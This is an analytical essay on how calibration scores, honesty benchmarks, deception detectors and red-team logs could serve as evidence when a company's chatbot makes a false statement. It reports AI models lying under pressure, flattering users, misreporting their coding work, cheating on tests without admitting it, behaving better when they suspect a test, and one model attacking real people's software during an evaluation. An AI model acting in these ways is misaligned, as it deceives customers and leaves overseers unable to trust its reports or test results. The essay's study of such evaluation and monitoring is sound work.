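The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the model's probability of being correct, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and at 90% it loses nine. Ordinary grading is equivalent to a threshold of zero, so a model should always guess. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

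Under this scheme, overconfidence lowers a model's score. With a threshold of 60%, the pharmacy assistant would answer the questions on which it states 70% confidence. It is right on only half of them, so it would lose an average of a quarter of a point per question.

A tester can check whether a model follows such instructions by changing the threshold and seeing how its answers and errors change. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports such a test on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. When the model was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 53.5%, though it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. Its decisions did depend on both its confidence and the instruction, but a company that writes "answer only if you are 80% sure" in its bot's instructions can't assume the bot will apply an 80% threshold.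 Enforcing the threshold in separate software would be safer.

#### Current models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. It has 6,000 factual questions on subjects including law, health and business, and its instructions, quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. The benchmark has an unusual definition of "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

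Many models guessed nearly every time. The Decoder reported a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro, the leading model on the benchmark when it came out. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51% in September 2026 and got four percentage points more of the questions right, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Other updates have increased guessing. Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than the model before it, and The Decoder put its rate at 50%, up 14 points. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. A deployer's bot may therefore guess more after a switch to a new version, even if the deployer changes nothing else.

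In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 with the easiest questions removed, Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but its answers were less reliable than Gemini 4 Carbon's. Fable 5.1 had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't get right) of 11%, which imply it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. When the models gave a full answer, Fable 5.1 was wrong about 24% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon about 7%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

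Abstention can also explain nearly all the difference in hallucination rates between two models. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered 38.8% of questions correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined far more often. But GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions, and a support bot that declined as often would not save its owner much work.

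### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use test results to choose a threshold, so that a limit on errors also holds for questions nobody has asked yet. Suppose the pharmacy chain has 999 dosage questions with known answers, and wants at most 1% of future dosage questions to receive a wrong answer. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong answers W that the assistant would have sent. It then picks the lowest threshold at which

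(W + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) ≤ 0.01

so W can be at most nine. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next question goes wrong. The mathematics then guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to the next question is no more than 1%.

The guarantee is useful because it holds even if the model is poor or its confidence is badly calibrated. If the confidence is uninformative, the threshold rises until the assistant answers almost nothing. A better-known version produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. An assistant could then answer when the set contains one answer and pass the question on when it contains several.

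The guarantee requires the test questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared was equally likely. The guarantee no longer holds if customers ask harder questions than the testers did or if the company changes the model. It is also an average over possible test sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low.

Even when the assumption holds, the 1% limit is a share of all dosage questions, including those the assistant declines. If the assistant answered only 5% of them, a fifth of its answers could be wrong. The limit also doesn't apply separately to questions about children's doses unless the chain runs the procedure on a set of those questions. A company could truthfully tell a court that its system had a mathematical guarantee even if the guarantee was nearly irrelevant to the answer in dispute.

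### Training for calibration, and "Commit or Abstain?"

Developers can also make calibration a goal of training. Suppose a model has a chance p of being right and states a confidence c, and training penalises it by the Brier score. Its average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c equals p. Both exaggeration and false modesty cost it points. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

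Demir describes the decision model, a new kind of system trained for this purpose. It is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option in a fixed list instead of writing text. The startup TypeSafe trained the first one, Jev, to match its probabilities to outcomes rather than to human preferences, and released it in September 2026. Other developers have since built an open version using proper scoring rules.

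In Demir's experiment, in which the right summary of a cited case was sometimes missing, Jev and three other decision models took the same test as the six general-purpose models. The results for two of each kind show the trade-off:

| Model | Picked a wrong summary when none was right | Abstained when a right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
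| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev was the most cautious of the ten, but it abstained on about a quarter of the answerable questions. At the same rate of needless abstention, Gemini correctly abstained more often than any decision model. The decision models' advantage is that users can adjust the threshold for abstaining. The probability these models assigned to "none of these" separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.89.

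The most useful result for a company came from combining models. Gemini alone cited a wrong summary on 18.4% of the questions. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider chose the same one, this fell to 9.4%, while the share of right answers barely changed (78.0% against 78.5%). The share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added about 1% to the cost, so a company that skips this check will find it hard to justify the decision.

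Demir also used Jev's probabilities to train Qwen3-8B, a small model that a law firm could run on its own computers. The training lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.504 to 0.025. But it was right on only 63.8% of the questions, and when no summary was right, it still picked one 31.2% of the time. Its calibration may not carry over to other tasks, because Demir trained it on the same kind of question used in the test. Demir cites studies showing that decision models' calibration changes with the wording of a question, and that Jev can stay confident when the material contains nothing relevant to the answer.

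### The number in court

Calibration is the only evidence that attaches a probability to the single statement in dispute, whereas honesty evaluations, red-team logs and monitoring describe the system more generally. Suppose the pharmacy chain's log shows that the assistant was 99% confident in the dose it gave, and answers with that confidence had been right 99% of the time in earlier tests on dosage questions. The dose was wrong, but the chain had a specific reason to trust it. This is better evidence than an average accuracy rate, and it suits a rule based on what the company had reason to believe beforehand.

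The tests must cover the relevant kind of question, which is especially important for calibration because of the hard-easy effect. They should also resemble the bot's real work. Most of the evidence above comes from multiple-choice questions, where the model picks from fixed options. A support bot writes several sentences, each of which may contain a separate claim, so a confidence score for the whole reply may reveal little about the sentence that misled the customer.

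The wording must also convey the doubt. If the assistant was 60% confident and wrote "Yes, you can take another dose", the log is evidence against the chain, because its own system had put the chance of error at 40% and the answer showed the customer no doubt. Under the standard that Evans and colleagues propose, a statement that is more likely true than false can still be negligent if it sounds certain. A court applying the reasonable-grounds rule should reach the same result, because the chain had grounds only for saying "probably".

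An answer that expresses uncertainty, such as "There is about a 60% chance that your ticket qualifies," may not be false even if the ticket turns out not to qualify. The customer would have to show that 60% was the wrong figure, and calibration results would be the best evidence for either side. Words are less precise than numbers, since a customer may read "likely" as a promise. If a bot hedges every answer in the same way, the hedges are no better than a standing warning, because customers can't use them to tell weak answers from strong ones.

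A court can also consider the confidence threshold above which a company lets its bot answer. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, a company that sets the threshold at 50% treats the harm of a wrong answer as no greater than the benefit of a right one. That may be reasonable for film recommendations but is indefensible for painkillers, and a pharmacy chain that chose such a threshold would have trouble proving reasonable grounds even if its assistant were perfectly calibrated. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool should choose the threshold, not the seller, because the choice is a decision about acceptable risk and the stakes vary by case. A customer talking to a pharmacy's bot can't set the threshold, so the pharmacy should have to justify it.

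Not recording confidence is a poor strategy under a reverse onus, though some companies may prefer it because a log full of answers at 60% confidence would help claimants. Without a confidence figure for the statement in dispute, the company has to defend it with an error rate for the whole group, and the court can ask why the company didn't use a check that might have shown which answers to hold back.

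## Honesty evaluations

An honesty evaluation tests whether a model's statements match what it internally represents as true, which may differ from what is true. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a customer asks its sales bot how long she has.

| | The bot says what it represents as true | The bot says something else |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | It represents the period as 30 days and says 30 | It represents the period as 14 days, says 30 to close the sale, and happens to be right |
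| The answer is wrong | It represents the period as 60 days and says 60 | It represents the period as 30 days and says 60 to close the sale |

A customer who is told "60 days" when the correct answer is 30 loses the same amount of money whether the bot made a mistake or lied, but the shop has to fix a different fault in each case. An honest mistake calls for better documents or a better model, whereas a lie means that the bot had the right answer but something in its training or instructions made it give another. Accuracy tests can easily miss lies because testers usually ask neutral questions, and the bot will answer correctly when it has no sale to close.

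Some false statements come from a model that has no settled answer, so they are neither honest mistakes nor lies. DeepSeek-V3 presumably had no settled answer when it gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that developers often present accuracy tests as honesty tests, so a model that learns more facts appears to become more honest. Their benchmark measures accuracy and honesty separately, using 1,500 examples. Each is built around a question with a known answer, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020 (11.4%).

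The testers give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false figure would be useful, such as drafting a press statement. Then they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief and inconsistent ones as "no belief".

A second language model, the grader, reads all the replies and extracts the answer from each. A program then compares them. If the model's answer under pressure differs from its belief, the model has lied. If its belief differs from the known fact, the model is inaccurate, whether or not it lied. Vague replies such as "some people say" count as evasion.

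*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In the kind closest to a company's chatbot, the standing instructions privately tell the model certain facts and encourage it to give the user a false account. A deployer that wrote such instructions would have created the pressure itself, and the instructions would be the best evidence against it. Other examples ask a model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, stand by an earlier lie, or write disinformation on request. A model that writes disinformation for someone who asked for it hasn't deceived that person. An overall lying rate therefore mixes different kinds of failure, and a deployer should look at the examples in which the model misleads its own user.

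In the first results, all the leading models lied often. Of the ten that Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of the examples, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a company could not have cited how advanced its model was as evidence that it was honest.

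The headline honesty score is 100% minus the lying rate, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no clear belief count the same as honest answers. A model that evaded every question would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model in the comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of the examples. A court should therefore look separately at how often the model was honest, evaded or lied.

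The grader also makes mistakes. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the grader's 86.4% of the time. As another check, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier answers had been truthful. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. That supports the verdicts, though a model might admit to lying because the question suggests that it had.

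### Newer scores

Developers now publish honesty results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card, reports that the model scored 95.4% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, the same as the best earlier Claude models. But on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge, it answered 70.2% of the questions correctly, against about 46% for the best earlier model. The model's knowledge improved greatly but its honesty under pressure did not, so neither score can be used to measure both.

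MASK may be too imprecise to distinguish between models that score this high. A score of 95.4% implies a lying rate of 4.6%, while the original grader's labels differed from human labels in 13.6% of examples. Unless the grading has improved a lot since 2025, a score one point higher would give a company little reason to switch to a rival model.

Some newer tests are closer to the disputes that reach court. One checks whether a model accepts a question's false premise, and Mythos Preview handled 80.0% of these questions honestly. In another, the request needs a tool the model doesn't have, and Mythos Preview scored 84.8%, up from 61.8%. In a third, material the request depends on is missing, and it scored 93.8%, up from 80.8%. In the Walters case, ChatGPT invented a lawsuit from a link it could not open, so a score for missing material would have been much more useful there than the general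 benchmarks OpenAI's expert mentioned. A 6% failure rate would still be high for a service that summarises court documents.

A model can also misreport its own work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic found dishonest summaries of coding work in 4.6% of cases for the newer model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a bot tells a customer "I have cancelled your order", the customer often has no quick way to check, so companies whose bots take actions should run a similar test. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, introduced RealityTest, which it describes as a test of whether systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, in speech and text and in five languages.

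In a 9 September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. That caveat is sensible, but it would make it hard for OpenAI to argue in court that a clean result was enough. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Argon also has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. A developer can evidently make a model that guesses less but is harder for outsiders to monitor.

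### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It can happen without anyone instructing the model to deceive. A customer who writes "I'm sure I can still return this" puts pressure on the bot to agree, even if she sincerely believes it.

The usual test is to ask a model a question, record its answer, dispute it and ask again. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues ran this test on three models, using mathematics and medical questions. The models gave way in 58.19% of cases. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.66%, which is the relevant figure for a false statement. A company that trained its model never to change a disputed answer would eliminate those errors but lose the corrections, which were about three times as common.

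Newer models are probably less sycophantic. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that sycophancy is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. A deployer would still have to test for sycophancy with its own questions, because a pharmacy's customers push for different answers than a mathematics student does. The Hamm court left open whether a company is liable for errors that users provoke with leading questions. If customers often ask such questions, a reasonable company would include them in its tests.

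### Detectors that read internal activity

A lie detector for a model uses the numbers the model computes while it writes. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers find the weights from examples in which they know whether the model was honest. A high total signals deception.

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested such probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained the probes on simple cases, such as instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on harder ones, including a simulated trader hiding insider dealing. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

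Even with those error rates, most alarms would be false if lies were rare. Suppose a bot sends 10,000 replies, of which 20 are lies. A detector that catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest replies would flag 19 lies and about 100 honest replies, so only about 16% of its alarms would be correct. That may be good enough for choosing which replies a person should read, since they would read about 119 instead of 10,000, but an alarm alone would be poor proof that the bot lied to a particular customer.

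If a detector doesn't flag a reply, that is even weaker evidence that the reply was true, because an honest mistake shouldn't trigger it. Many deployers couldn't run a detector, since they rent models whose internal activity they can't see. They would have to rely on the developer's results, which were obtained with the model under different instructions.

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity to make it more honest. Ren and colleagues trained two small Llama models so that their internal activity more closely resembled their activity when told to be honest. This raised their honesty scores by 6.6 and 13.1 percentage points. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the same models' scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Neither method stopped the lying, but adding an instruction takes almost no effort, so a company would need a good reason to leave it out.

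### Training models to confess

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty. Admitting to cheating could not lower the reward for the answer, so hiding it would not earn the model a higher reward.

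On tests designed to provoke misconduct, OpenAI estimated an average 4.4% chance that its model would misbehave and then fail to confess. This seems to be a share of all answers, so a court would also need to know how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of answers, for example, it failed to confess to 22% of its misconduct (4.4 ÷ 20). The model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't recognised.

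Without such training, models may be much less forthcoming. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models in an AISI test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its detection system may have missed some cases.

A model's confession comes after its answer, but perhaps before the customer signs. The confession could then remove the company's defence under section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act, as a customer's complaint could. A company that collects confessions should therefore have its software hold back or correct the answer at once.

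### What the scores are worth in court

A good honesty score makes one explanation of a false statement less likely, namely that the model had the right answer and gave another. It does not show that the model had the right answer. Suppose a bot answers yes-or-no questions, its beliefs are wrong 10% of the time, and it lies 2% of the time whether they are right or wrong. Its error rate is

0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.6%

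(The few lies that contradict a wrong belief happen to be true.) If the company eliminated every lie, the error rate would fall only to 10%. In a case like Sam's invented login policy, where the bot probably had no correct answer to conceal, even a perfect MASK score would have helped Anysphere little.

Honesty evaluations matter more where the deployer profits from a false answer. The Law Commission imagines an AI system that learns to win investors with false statements. Such a system might answer neutral questions very accurately. Asking it the same questions in a sales conversation, under its real instructions, would show whether its answers changed. A company that had only the neutral results would have a serious gap in its evidence.

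A bad score is much stronger evidence than a good one. If a shop's own test shows that its bot gives the right return period when nobody is buying and a longer one when somebody is, the shop is in a similar position to the barge owners in *Howard Marine*, who had the correct figure in their own files. It could hardly say that it trusted the longer figure. The result might also expose the shop to a criminal charge. In the Law Commission's example, a report showing that the system lies to close deals could help establish the awareness of risk required for a charge of recklessness.

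A company might therefore prefer not to run the test. Under a reverse onus, skipping it is risky for a company whose bot sells things, because the company must explain why it trusted the bot's answers without checking whether the obvious incentive to make a sale affected them.

The general lying rate in a developer's system card is an average, so it is weak evidence of how a deployer's bot describes the deployer's refund terms. Public questions are also a weakness, because a model may have merely learned the test. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of their examples and kept 500 private to detect this. A company should likewise keep some of its questions from whoever trains or adjusts the bot.

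### Whether there is a belief to test

An honesty evaluation seems to measure nothing if a model has no beliefs, because a model without beliefs cannot lie in the ordinary sense. On this view, a language model just predicts text, and a different prompt leads to a different prediction.

Ren and colleagues reply that the word need only mean a consistent answer that also guides related answers. For example, a model that represents Paris as the capital of France will also direct a traveller from the south of the country to Paris. They found that larger models passed the consistency checks more often. Experiments on how LLaMA models represent truth internally also support this view.

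A harder problem is that a model's answers to neutral questions may not reflect what guides its conduct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during an AISI cybersecurity test. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. One could interpret the direct answer as the model's belief and the reasoning as an excuse, or conclude that it had no single belief. MASK would also score a model as fully honest if it told the same lie under neutral and pressured questioning.

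A court can apply the reasonable-grounds rule without deciding whether a model has beliefs, because the rule concerns what the company knew. A company can know that its bot gives one customer an answer of 30 days and another an answer of 60, and that inconsistency undermines trust in the bot's answers whatever causes it. The question of belief would need to be answered only if the company argued that the model sincerely believed its false statement and that this belief should count in the company's favor.

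### Whether the standard rewards seeming credible

Assessors can reward only what they can check. A developer that trains a model to satisfy them therefore trains it to seem truthful to them, which differs from being truthful when the assessors are mistaken or easily impressed. For this reason, critics of the proposal by Evans and colleagues think its standard would measure credibility rather than truthfulness. The training on human feedback that OpenAI's expert described in *Walters* carries the same risk.

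The critics also expect a ban on false statements to lead to other forms of deception. A sales bot that may not say "this hat blocks all ultraviolet light" can say that the hat "passed an ultraviolet test" and let the shopper infer the banned claim. It can also claim to be unsure about a defect it has good evidence for. Customers who know that the bot has passed a truthfulness test may be less careful about what it implies, so they could end up worse off than with a bot that sometimes lies crudely. MASK would not detect any of this, because it counts only explicit falsehoods, not what a model withholds.

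As a partial remedy, Evans and colleagues suggest asking the system follow-up questions, such as whether its last answer was misleading. A certifier could do this in thousands of test conversations. But few shoppers would think to ask, and a system that has detailed information about its user might predict when it could mislead her without being caught.

For most companies' bots, testers can avoid rewarding wrong answers that sound credible by checking answers against records, such as a shop's actual return policy. Grading should use such records wherever they exist, and a score based only on whether people found the answers convincing deserves little weight. Disputed questions of history or medicine may have no such record, and assessors may share a common misconception. Courts would have the same problem with these questions, because the claimant must first prove that the statement was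 false.

The objection about misleading truths is stronger, and a reasonable-grounds rule limited to false statements would only partly answer it. Existing law covers some misleading truths. English courts can treat a half-truth as a misrepresentation, and the American and Australian rules prohibit misleading conduct as well as false statements. A company should therefore test what customers conclude from its bot's answers, for instance by asking a sample of customers what they think the hat does.

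### Whether the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it does with customers. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models could tell tests from real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

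Suppose a model lies 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time otherwise, and recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Customers would get a lie 10% of the time. A larger test would not help, because it would only measure the 2.8% more precisely.

Models often don't say when they suspect they are being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Checking a model's replies for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases in which it recognizes a test.

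If a model recognises a test but behaves no differently, the recognition is harmless, so a court should care mainly about its effect on behaviour. Anthropic's investigators examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treats the situation as a test and that this influences a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company offers little estimate of how large the influence was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse. This criticism is fair because nobody can correct an evaluation score for the influence without knowing its size and direction.

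After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and AISI agreed that newer models behaved better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being tested.

Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, as Ren and colleagues did by avoiding stock names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe". AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software builders to give models realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal the test. It also lists OpenAI's other checks, including monitoring models during training and internal use. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates models, wants outside evaluators to have access to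 models' internal activity so that they can look for unspoken awareness of being tested and alter the activity during a test. If a model lies more when evaluators suppress its suspicion, its ordinary score overstated its honesty.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to have thought the situation was simulated. In court, then, a company can't dismiss a lie in testing by saying that the model knew nobody would be hurt, because the same model may mistake a real customer for a simulated one. But if the model behaved well while suspecting a test, the company needs some further reason to expect the same behaviour in use.

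How much this matters depends on the bot. A shop can copy its test questions from real conversations and use the same instructions and documents, so a model would have little to help it tell a tester's question about a return period from a customer's. Elaborate scenarios that tempt a model to deceive are easier to recognise as tests, so the doubt is most serious for the most intensive tests for lying.

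## Red-team logs

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults. Its most useful product for a court is a log of what testers asked, what the system answered and what the company did about it. The log may show that the company had tested the kind of statement in dispute. A company's claim that it red-teamed a system proves little by itself. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on the scope or structure of these exercises or on how to assess them, and some researchers fear that they can be more for show than for protection.

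### What a log of false statements contains

Existing formats for recording failures are a good start. The platform described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) stores each failure with its prompt, answer, severity, time, model identifier and full conversation. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) includes a form for reporting security flaws, which also has a place for the steps that reproduce the flaw.

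A log of false statements should also include the correct answer and its source, because an invented refund period looks like a real one. It should record who the tester was, since a pharmacist will notice a wrong dose that a programmer would miss. The system version should cover the bot's instructions and documents as well as the model, because a change to any of them can change the answers. The log should also record who decided what to do about each failure, what they changed and how the system did in a retest.

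Testers can base their questions on past failures. A question with a false premise, such as when a non-existent login policy took effect, would test for the fault behind Sam's email. Questions about named people matter because Aesthetify's bot said the company's directors had qualifications they did not have. Testers who ask for sources should open each one, because the bot may cite a real court decision that does not support its claim.

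The testers' instructions belong in the log too, because they influence what testers look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reproduces instructions from KAIST, a South Korean university, that told testers to think of stereotypes and make the AI say something harmful. A tester following those instructions would be unlikely to discover that a bot invents refund terms.

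Testers should also log the attempts that caused no failure and how often they tried each question. Otherwise nobody can tell a fault that appears every time from one that appeared once in 50 attempts.

### Why a success rate is not an error rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that made the system fail. Suppose a pharmacy chain's testers ask its assistant 400 misleading questions and get false answers to 120, a success rate of 30%. If only one customer question in 1,000 is like these and the assistant gets 1% of the rest wrong, its error rate in use is still about 1%. The attack success rate can also be lower than the error rate in use, because customers may ask things the testers never thought of.

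The success rate also depends on how testers count. If a question produces a false answer 5% of the time, a tester who asks it once has a 5% chance of success. A tester who asks it 50 times and counts any false answer as a success has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A company that reports a fall from 92% to 5% may therefore have changed only how it counts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing success rates often doesn't show which system is safer, because the rates measure different things.

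*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares two ways of predicting how a new model will behave in use. One tests it on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other takes a random sample of real conversations and has the new model write the next reply in place of the old one. For types of banned content whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the replayed conversations correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is little better than chance.

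Replaying conversations can produce inaccurate forecasts. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 conversations, when the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the method did no better than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. It is still a more sensible source for an error rate than red-team logs, because it starts with questions people actually asked.

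### Coverage and severity

One confirmed failure proves that the system can fail in that way, and the most serious error in the log shows that its errors can be at least that serious. The log can also show which foreseeable subjects the testers covered. If a clinic's log contains no questions about its doctors' qualifications, a court could hold that gap against the clinic, because the Hamm court thought such questions were obvious.

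Estimating how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered is harder. Ecologists have a similar problem with unseen species. They can use the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species from the share of observed animals whose species has appeared only once. If 1,000 customer conversations include 20 kinds of failure that each occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new kind is about 2%.

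In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a related method that gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure. Unlike an ordinary confidence limit, this one remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. In an experiment with records of real coding sessions, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance was below 10%.

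The guarantee holds only if the test tasks resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. A red-team log usually doesn't meet this condition. If 200 attempts in a row reveal nothing new, the testers may have run out of ideas, and customers could still find new errors. The method also ignores severity, so an undiscovered error that could kill someone counts the same as one that gives a wrong opening time.

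### Forecasting rare failures

A test that finds no errors cannot rule out rare ones in a widely used system. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures by extracting more information from each test question. They estimated the probability that a question would produce the unwanted answer, even if that probability was tiny. Most of the risk comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, so they studied how these grow as the number of questions increases. They converted each probability p into a score:

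score = −ln(−ln p)

Each tenfold increase in the number of questions raised the highest score by roughly the same amount. Jones and colleagues therefore fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

Suppose the pharmacy chain finds that the worst question in 100 produces a false answer 0.1% of the time, and the worst in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The line predicts about 4.6% for the worst question in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. The chain would have reason to add a safeguard before anyone had seen the failure.

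Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on large sets of generated questions seeking dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst question were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. They also forecast how often models would choose harmful actions in multiple-choice questions, but did not test false statements.

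A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% would count as accurate if the true figure was anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The method also assumes that later questions will come from the same source as the test questions, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that the method requires access to the distribution of inputs after release. Such a forecast is better evidence that a company should have added a safeguard than that a particular answer was reliable.

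### One log, two decisions

A log proves both that the company looked for faults and what it knew. Suppose that on 3 March a pharmacist working for the chain asks the assistant how to space a child's medicine, "since the leaflet allows six doses a day", when it actually allows four. In seven of 20 attempts, the assistant accepts the premise and gives a timetable for six. The pharmacist logs the answers with the assistant's version and the correct limit, and rates the fault as severe. Later entries will depend on how the managers respond.

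| | Fault fixed | Fault left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Delay the launch | Launch now and review next quarter |
| Fix | Software checks every dose against the leaflet | None |
| Retest | 300 new questions with false premises about doses, no errors | None |
| Launch | 20 March | 10 March |

In May the assistant tells a parent that six doses are fine, and the child falls ill. If the chain fixed the fault, it has evidence about this kind of question, an error rate probably below 1%, and a safeguard designed to catch this mistake. It could still lose if it changed the assistant after the retest, or if the court thinks 1% is too high for children's doses. The new questions matter because a repair may work only for the original wording, much as Aesthetify's filter looked for a single word.

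If the chain did not fix the fault, the log is the parent's best evidence, because it shows that the chain's pharmacist had found a failure rate of 35% on almost the same question. As in *Howard Marine*, the company's own files undermine its defence. The log would also help the parent in an ordinary negligence claim, because it proves that the chain foresaw the error.

Releasing a system with a known fault can be reasonable. If the assistant sometimes gets the year the chain was founded wrong, few customers will suffer. But the chain should record its reasons when it makes the decision, not after a complaint.

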